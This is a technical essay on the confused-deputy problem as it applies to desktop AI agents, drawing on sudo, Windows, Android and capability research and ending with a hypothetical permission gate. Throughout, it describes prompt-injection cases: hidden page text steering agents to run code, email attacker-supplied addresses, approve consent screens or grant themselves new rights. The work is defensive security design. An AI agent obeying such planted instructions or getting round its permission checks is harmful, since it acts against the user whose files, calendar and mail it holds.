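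They rejected capabilities because a badly written deputy could still use its own capabilities instead of the requester's. Dawoud and Bugiel (2019) later built a version of Android that represents permissions as capabilities and removes the ambient authority apps get from their user IDs.

### The five cases compared

In the table, the deputy is the program that held the authority the requester lacked.

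| Case | Requester | Deputy | Exception | Missing check | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sudo editor rule | A user allowed to edit one file | The editor | It runs as administrator | What the editor can start or change | sudoedit runs the editor with the user's own rights |
| Windows silent elevation | A program with ordinary rights | A selected Microsoft program | It gains administrator rights without a prompt | Who controls the settings it uses | A prompt each time and a separate profile |
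| Windows UI Access | A program with ordinary rights | An accessibility tool | It can operate administrator windows | Who controls the components it loads | Individual fixes and a separate account |
| macOS list | A program the user hasn't allowed to click | A listed app | It can click without the user's permission | Whether anyone has altered the app | Mitigated by 2019, method not stated |
| Android | An app without a permission | An app with the permission | An open component accepts any app's messages | Whether the sender has the permission | Individual fixes; IPC Inspection proposed |

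The repairs in the last column that go beyond individual flaws take one of two forms. sudoedit and IPC Inspection take authority away from the deputy while it serves the requester. The Windows redesign leaves the deputy considerable authority but stops the requester from influencing it through shared settings. The second approach is harder for a desktop agent, because an agent has to read other people's writing to be useful.

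### What a model changes

Tymshare's compiler and the five deputies in the table ran code that people had written in advance, so a requester had to find something harmful that the code would already do. That made it possible to search Android apps for dangerous paths and close them one at a time. In a desktop agent, a model chooses each action. Anything it reads could lead to any action its software allows, and nobody can list all the paths from a sentence on a web page to a click.

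This rules out one kind of repair but not the others. For example, sudoedit still works if an agent chooses the editor's commands, because the editor has only the user's rights. Training can make bad choices less frequent, but the agent's authority still has to be limited as strictly as an unpredictable person's would be.

### What pixels change

Programs acted on screen positions before desktop agents existed. Objective-See describes Mac adware that looked up the position of a security prompt and then clicked its "Allow" button. Apple eventually restricted which programs could send clicks. This does little to restrain a desktop agent, because the user has deliberately given it permission to send clicks. The risk then depends on which button each click presses.

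If the agent's software can match the click position to a named button in a known window just before it clicks, the gate can compare that button with the approval, as sudo compares a file name with a rule. This is the same remedy as in the older systems, with an extra step to identify the object. If the gate can't reliably identify the button, as may happen with a remote desktop that shows only a picture of another computer, it should prompt the user or refuse. Better vision would reduce wrong clicks, but the gate still couldn't detect those that occurred.

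### What ordinary content changes

Requests hidden in ordinary content require a different remedy. When one Android app sends another a message, Android can identify the sender and reduce the receiver's permissions. A web page usually reaches an agent as a reply to the agent's own request, and IPC Inspection doesn't reduce permissions after a reply. Felt and colleagues knew that a malicious reply could mislead an app, but they left this case out because they considered it uncommon and covering it would have broken legitimate apps. Beer Cloud, for instance, would have lost its location permission as soon as it received a barcode from the scanner. Misleading replies are one of the main ways to attack an agent that reads web pages and email.

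Extending the rule to replies would make the agent nearly useless. Suppose a user asks an agent to read a restaurant's web page and put its opening hours in a calendar. The agent can read web pages, edit the calendar and send email. The page's author has none of these rights on the user's computer, so the overlap between their permissions is empty:

{read pages, edit calendar, send email} ∩ ∅ = ∅.

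The agent would lose access to the calendar as soon as it read the page. A separate copy of the agent could read the page instead, just as IPC Inspection can run separate copies of an app, but the opening hours would still have to reach a copy that can edit the calendar. That copy would lose its permissions too if the rule applied to what it received.

The page's author should be able to influence the hours in the calendar entry, but not which appointments the agent deletes or whom it emails. A rule that compares only the two parties' permissions can't make that distinction, so the gate also needs the user's request as an input.

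## Repairs that tie permission to the request

By the time an action reaches the permission check, the user's request has usually become a click or a piece of text that doesn't show who wanted it. Hardy's remedy for the compiler was the capability, which combines an object's name with the right to use it. Capabilities prevent the compiler's mistake but only partly address the other mistakes that desktop agents make.

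### The case for capabilities

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. To act on an object for someone else, a deputy needs a designation, which identifies the object, and a right to use it.
2. On most systems, the two arrive separately. The requester supplies the designation, and the deputy already holds the right.
3. The system can therefore combine one party's designation with another party's right, as Tymshare's did when it opened the billing file.
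4. A capability contains both, and no program can forge one.
5. If every request has to designate its objects by capability, a requester can't name anything it has no right to use.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, trace the second premise to the access control list, which the system keeps with the object and which identifies the users who may use it. Programs need some other way to refer to the object, usually a shared set of names such as file paths. Anyone can write down a path, even without any right to the file. Miller and colleagues call the alternative Property A, "No Designation Without Authority", and argue that no system based on access control lists can have it.

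With capabilities, Hardy's compiler would use the user's capability to write the debugging output and its own to write the statistics file. The user would have no capability for the billing file and so couldn't pass one on. The compiler's programmers wouldn't need to know that the billing file existed, whereas the patches Hardy rejected all depended on knowing which files to protect.

Property D, "No Ambient Authority", is weaker and requires only that a program select the access right it is using. Miller and colleagues compare such rights to keys. A compiler with one key from the company and another from the user can keep them apart by labeling each with its purpose. But if it tries every key until one opens the door, it can become a confused deputy again. An AI agent that tries the next saved password after a login is refused would make the same mistake.

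Property A implies Property D, because a request that designates an object by capability also selects which permission to use. The paper rates ordinary Unix and Windows file permissions as a "danger" for confused deputies, key-like systems as "better" and object capabilities as "best". It doesn't claim that even object capabilities make programs immune, since no security model can stop people from writing bad programs.

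Tyler Close (2009) argues in *ACLs Don't* that access control lists can't support correct decisions when an interaction has more than two principals, because the necessary information is lost when one program sends a message to another. He attributes clickjacking to this flaw, along with cross-site request forgery, in which one website gets the user's browser to send a request to another site where the user is signed in. A desktop agent reading a web page already involves three principals: the user, the page's author and the agent itself.

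Close's claim applies to lists that record only who may use each object. A system can keep such a list, add the missing fact, as Tymshare did with its call for switching hats, and base its decision on both.

Alan Karp, who also works on capabilities, gives a short definition in *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, a mailing-list thread Miller started in 2026: "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." The definition is easy to remember but too broad, because it also covers the payment services that Gallo's definition excludes.

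Karp adds that least privilege, the principle of giving each program only the rights it needs, has nothing to do with the problem. Least privilege doesn't prevent a deputy from being confused, but removing rights it doesn't need still limits the damage.

In a separate discussion on a mailing list of the web standards body W3C, Miller gives two reasons for making requesters put permissions in the request itself: only permissions the requester holds can then apply, and only those the requester chose to include. The first limit gives little protection on a personal computer, where the user has the right to delete every appointment in the calendar. The second gives much more, because if the user's request includes only a capability to add one event, the agent can't use it to delete the others.

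### Requests that name no object

The capability argument is about what a requester can name. But Rajani, Garg and Rezk's *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016) shows that a requester can sometimes misuse a deputy without naming anything.

They compare the two approaches in a small formal language. Each storage location r has an owner, O(r), and ρ is the principal whose authority a piece of code runs with. The code may write to r only if

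ρ ≥ O(r),

which means that ρ ranks at least as high as the location's owner. Under access control, the system checks this condition when the code writes to r. Under capabilities, it checks earlier and stops the code from ever holding a write capability that it isn't entitled to use.

Suppose some code may write to r₁ but not to r₂, and it tries to store a capability for r₂ in r₁. Access control allows this because the code is writing only to r₁. The capability version prevents it because the code may not hold a capability for r₂. This earlier check protects the compiler, since the user's code could never obtain a capability for the billing file to pass on. Rajani and colleagues prove that access control permits everything the capability version permits, and more.

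However, they prove that this protection is incomplete. Capabilities stop many attacks in which the requester explicitly designates the object, but not all attacks in which the designation is implicit. Suppose a backup program holds capabilities for a folder of current files and an archive. It asks the requester whether the archive is out of date and overwrites it if the answer is yes. A requester with no right to change the archive can destroy it by falsely answering yes, without passing a capability or naming a folder.

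Web pages influence agents in much the same way. A page's author doesn't need to give the agent a capability for the user's mail, because the agent already has one and the page's text can affect how the model uses it. The objection is therefore more serious for AI agents than for compilers, because agents may act on any sentence they read.

Rajani and colleagues identify restrictions under which capabilities would prevent every confused-deputy attack in their language, but they say these restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. They instead propose *provenance tracking*, which records the principals that influenced each value. A simple version follows values as the program copies or computes with them, and needs fewer restrictions than capabilities do. A fuller version also tracks influence on the program's choices, which removes the remaining restrictions.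 The backup example requires the fuller version because the requester's answer affects only which branch of the program runs.

Such tracking is difficult with a language model. Siu and colleagues note that software would have to infer from the workings of a neural network which inputs led to an action, and that a perfect method may not exist. A tracker could cautiously treat everything the model has read as an influence on everything it does next, but it would then attribute every action after the first web page to that page's author. The agent would be as useless as one that lost its permissions with each reply under IPC Inspection.

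### An agent that works for several people

An agent can also hold capabilities from more than one requester. Suppose an office assistant works for both Ana and Ben. Ana has given it a capability to read the budget, and Ben has given it one for a shared folder. Ben then asks for a summary of the company's finances. If the system checks only whether the assistant holds a valid capability, the assistant can use Ana's to read the budget for Ben.

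Gallo gives capabilities credit for ruling out the classic failure within a single step, when the capability arrives as part of the request. The problem returns if the agent keeps a capability and applies it later to someone else's request. Gallo's remedy is to give every step i a set of rights Cᵢ that comes from the request behind it, and to require

Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ.

The sign ⊆ means that the first set contains only rights that are also in the second, so the rights can only stay the same or shrink from one step to the next. The agent may hold Ana's and Ben's capabilities together, but the system checks each step only against the rights of the request that caused it. Ben's C₀ doesn't include the right to read the budget, so no later step of Ben's task can have it. If the agent drops a right, later steps of that task can't regain it either.

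Gallo's model assumes that the system can prove which step caused which, and Gallo leaves the method to other work. The model covers only straight chains of steps, so if Ana and Ben ask for a joint report, it doesn't determine whose rights apply when their two chains meet. A harder problem, which Gallo acknowledges, is that an agent under an attacker's influence could classify an action as self-initiated and start a new chain with its own rights. On a desktop, a sensible precaution would be to let only the agent's local program start a chain, and only in response to the user's input, so that the language model can't grant itself new rights.

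The local program, rather than the model, should also hold the capabilities. Labels such as "for Ana's task only" protect ordinary code because programmers write the code to respect them, but a model could ignore a label in its instructions. If the model receives only a reference such as "document 3", the local program can look up the real capability and refuse to use it for the wrong task.

### Applications that accept only clicks

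A practical objection is that existing desktop applications don't accept capabilities. A calendar app accepts a click on "Save" but can't receive proof that the user wanted the event. Rewriting every application isn't realistic.

The agent's program can still use capabilities up to the point where it generates the click. It can keep a reference to one button in one window, give the model a short name for it, and translate that name into an input event at the last moment. This is close to a capability, because the model can't click on anything it hasn't been given a name for. The protection ends once the click reaches the application, which responds with all of its own authority.

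Gallo's model allows different steps to describe rights in different terms, but its safety depends on the rules for converting one description into another. For example, "add an event" might translate into a click on "New", text in two fields and a click on "Save". If a developer instead translates it into "any click in the calendar app", the agent can delete events again, and the model won't detect a violation.

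Files are easier because Unix-like systems already have *file descriptors*, which Miller and colleagues consider nearly equivalent to object capabilities. A descriptor is a number that a program receives when it opens a file and then uses to access that file. An agent's local program could open the document the user chose and pass only its descriptor to a helper that edits it. If someone then replaced the document's path with a link to another file, the helper would still write to the original document. But the helper also needs a sandbox that prevents it from opening other files by name, because receiving a descriptor doesn't remove its ambient authority.

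### Rights that come from the user's choice

The user has to grant these capabilities somehow, and a prompt for each one would bring back careless approval. In *User-Driven Access Control* (2012), Roesner, Kohno and colleagues proposed drawing the permission from something the user does anyway. An application includes a button that belongs to the operating system, such as one for taking a picture. When the user presses it, the system lets the application use the camera for that purpose. A file chooser can work the same way, granting access only to the document the user selects.

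This way, the same person makes the choice and grants the right in a single action, which did not happen when Hardy's user typed a file name. AWare, the Android system that ties permissions to buttons and screens, relies on a similar connection but prompts the user the first time.

For a desktop agent, the method works best at the start of a task. The user could drop a document onto the agent's window, pick a calendar from a list or choose a recipient from the address book. Each choice would give the agent's program a capability for that object. If the agent needs another file later, it could open a file chooser instead of asking the user to approve access. Choosing a file takes a little more effort than pressing "Allow", but a user who has to find the file is less likely to grant access to the wrong one by reflex.

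The system must ensure that the person chooses the file. An agent that can click on the file chooser could grant itself access to any file in it, just as the agents in Hossen's test approved access on a consent screen. The chooser therefore needs the same protection from generated input as a security prompt.

Choosing an object also doesn't determine what the agent may do with it. A user who selects a spreadsheet may want the agent to correct one figure, but a capability to write to the file would let it replace every figure. The chooser could offer separate capabilities for reading and writing, though few file formats let a system grant access to a single cell.

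### What today's desktops can enforce

Some of these repairs need no new applications. The broadest is to run the agent under its own operating-system account, which Alpert described as a real boundary between an agent and its user's files. In 2025, Microsoft announced agent workspace, a Windows feature that gives an agent its own account and a separate desktop session.

A separate account for the agent can keep it away from the user's password files, even if a web page contains instructions to open them. It also makes actions easier to trace. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, by a team at Microsoft, points out that when the user and the agent share a session, other systems can't reliably tell which of them performed an action. With separate accounts, the computer's own logs could show this. If the user had signed the agent into a website with their own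 login, though, the site still couldn't tell the two apart.

Accounts are too coarse to separate one task from another. Miller and colleagues observe that giving a program its own account isn't the same as giving each running copy its own rights. An agent that summarizes a stranger's document and later edits the payroll uses the same account for both tasks, so that account must have access to both the document and the payroll. A separate account for each task would fix this, but the user would have to share the right files with each account.

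Timing problems need a different repair. Addressing input to a specific field, and checking that field again just before delivery, would handle most changes of focus. Siu and colleagues' framework assumes that each action finishes and returns a result before the next one starts. A batch of clicks and text breaks that assumption, so the check should cover each action in the batch separately.

Approvals also need to end. Object capabilities don't have an expiry date, and nobody can take one back from a program that holds it. Miller and colleagues describe a solution that dates from 1974. Suppose Alice wants to give Bob temporary access to Carol:

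1. Alice creates an intermediary that forwards messages to Carol.
2. She gives Bob access to the intermediary and keeps a control that can disconnect it.
3. Bob uses the intermediary as if it were Carol, and can share it with Ted.
4. Alice disconnects it, and neither Bob nor Ted can reach Carol any longer.

An agent's program could put such an intermediary between each task and the user's calendar, and disconnect it when the task ends. This fits the user's purpose better than a fixed limit such as OpenWork's 15 minutes, which may interrupt a long task or leave access open after a short one. A time limit would still be useful as a backup for tasks that never finish. The program would also have to decide how to handle an action in progress, because disconnecting halfway through a message could leave an unfinished draft. Gallo's model doesn't specify whether withdrawing a right should stop only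 future steps or also cancel those already under way.

For commands, the gate should compare the program that will finally run, an approach OpenClaw adopted after several incomplete repairs. If the gate can't determine that program, or can't identify the window that will receive some text, it should refuse. Refusals will frustrate users in applications with poor accessibility information, and vendors may be tempted to add an exception for each popular one. Hardy's account of Tymshare suggests that such exceptions would create new security holes. Whenever Tymshare added a condition under which programs could open files, Hardy writes, it made some previously secure programs insecure, and whenever it tightened a condition, it broke legitimate programs.

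### Plans written before the agent reads the page

None of these desktop repairs stops a web page from influencing which permitted action the model chooses. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), from researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, describes CaMeL, a system that limits this influence by dividing the work between two models.

One model receives the user's request but none of the content that the agent will read. It writes a short program that lists the steps of the task. The other model extracts information from web pages and messages but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each value came from, and applies a security policy before each action.

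If a user wants a restaurant's opening hours in a calendar, the first model might write a program that reads the page, extracts the hours and adds an event. The page's author can influence the hours, even by lying about them, but can't add a step that sends an email. Comparing the two parties' permissions couldn't distinguish between influencing the data and adding an action.

In Rajani and colleagues' terms, the design reduces implicit designation by keeping page text away from most of the agent's choices, but it can't remove all of it. If the program contains a branch such as "if the restaurant is closed on Friday, cancel the booking", whoever writes the page can choose the branch by changing the hours. The user has agreed to let the decision depend on the page, but may not have considered that the page could be false.

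This separation also makes the agent less flexible. A user who asks an agent to follow a setup guide wants the guide to determine the steps, but a plan written without reading the guide can't include those steps. Someone also has to write the security policies, and when a policy doesn't settle whether an action is allowed, the user gets another prompt.

Screen control makes planning harder still, because the first model would have to write its program without seeing the screen. It could plan to "add an event", but it would have no information about which buttons the calendar app has or whether a dialog would appear. The software could let the second model find the button for each step, but text on the screen could then lead it to choose the wrong one, so the gate would still need to identify the button independently.

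### One request through a repaired gate

The following hypothetical gate combines the repairs above. A user types "Put this restaurant's Friday hours in my calendar and email them to Sam" into the agent's own window. The user selects the web page, the calendar and Sam's address from lists that the agent can't click.

Before any model reads the page, the local program creates a record of the task:

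- **Requester:** the user, through the agent's own window.
- **Rights:** read this page, add one event to this calendar, send one email.
- **Sources:** the hours may come from the page, but the recipient must come from the user.
- **End:** when the event and the email are finished, or after 15 minutes.

The gate then compares every proposed action with the record:

```
function decide(action, task):
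    if task has ended:
        return REFUSE
    if task.rights does not include the action on this object:
        return ASK_USER
    if any value comes from a source not allowed to supply it:
        return ASK_USER

    target = the control that would receive the input now
    if target is unknown or does not match the action:
        return REFUSE
    deliver the input to target
    return ALLOW
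```

If the user approves an action at a prompt, the gate still checks the target before delivering the input. The prompt shows a description that the local program generates from the action, and the user has to select it before answering, so a stray Enter keypress can't approve anything.

Now suppose the page contains hidden instructions from a stranger, a call window appears while the agent is typing, and a browser extension also tries to use the agent. The last column lists an earlier failure that the same comparison would have stopped.

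| Proposed action | What the gate compares | Result | Earlier failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a task that the extension sends | The channel with the agent's own window | Refuse | Dispatch accepting an extension's instructions |
| Read the restaurant's page | The page with the one the user selected | Allow | |
| Run a program that the page recommends | The action with the task's rights | Ask | The calendar entry that ran code |
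| Add the Friday hours to the calendar | Rights, sources and target | Allow | |
| Type the event's title after the call window takes focus | The receiving field with the title field | Refuse | Text going to the wrong window |
| Email the hours to an address from the page | The address's source with the permitted source | Ask | The hidden recipient in the email test |
| Email the hours to Sam | Rights, sources and target | Allow | |
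| Add another event the next morning | The time with the end of the task | Refuse | Approvals that outlast their purpose |

The channel check runs before `decide`, because without a task there is no record to compare. After the refusal over the call window, the agent can take a new screenshot and try again. Liu and colleagues' visual guardrail could also warn about suspicious clicks, but it misses too many wrong clicks to replace the comparison of targets.

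The gate uses roughly the information that Surapani and colleagues use to describe a tool call: the chain of principals, the operation, its target, its arguments, the scope of the delegation, the time and session, and evidence of where content came from. Most of this is easy to record for the restaurant request, because the user selected the objects from lists. For "sort out my weekend", somebody or something would have to turn the sentence into rights. A model that sees only the user's words could propose them, and the user could correct the result. The user will get extra prompts if the proposal is too narrow, and the later comparisons will enforce the wrong limits if it is too broad.

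The record of sources can also disappear between tasks. Once the hours are in the calendar, the app stores them as ordinary text, and another task might read the event a week later and treat it as something the user wrote. Siu and colleagues warn that a violation at one step corrupts the context for later steps, and here the corrupted context would outlast the task. The gate would have to keep its own record of which events contain outside text, or treat everything in the calendar as outside text. The second option is simpler and probably safer, because other people can often send calendar invitations anyway.

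Even with complete records, the gate can allow an action that harms the user. If the restaurant's page gives the wrong hours, the agent will put them in the calendar and send them to Sam, exactly as the user asked. The harm could be greater if the user asks an agent to pay an invoice and lets the document supply the account number, because a forged invoice would pass every comparison. The user could require the account number to come from an earlier payment or a saved contact, but this would also block the first payment to every honest supplier until the user confirmed it.

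Permitted actions can also add up to something the user would have refused. The Microsoft team describes how an agent can reach a harmful result through a series of interface actions that each look harmless. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources on authorization for agents, list limiting this accumulation among the main unsolved problems. A gate could cap the number of emails or the total amount of money in a task, but it is much harder to limit what someone could learn by combining twenty documents that the agent had permission to read one at a time.
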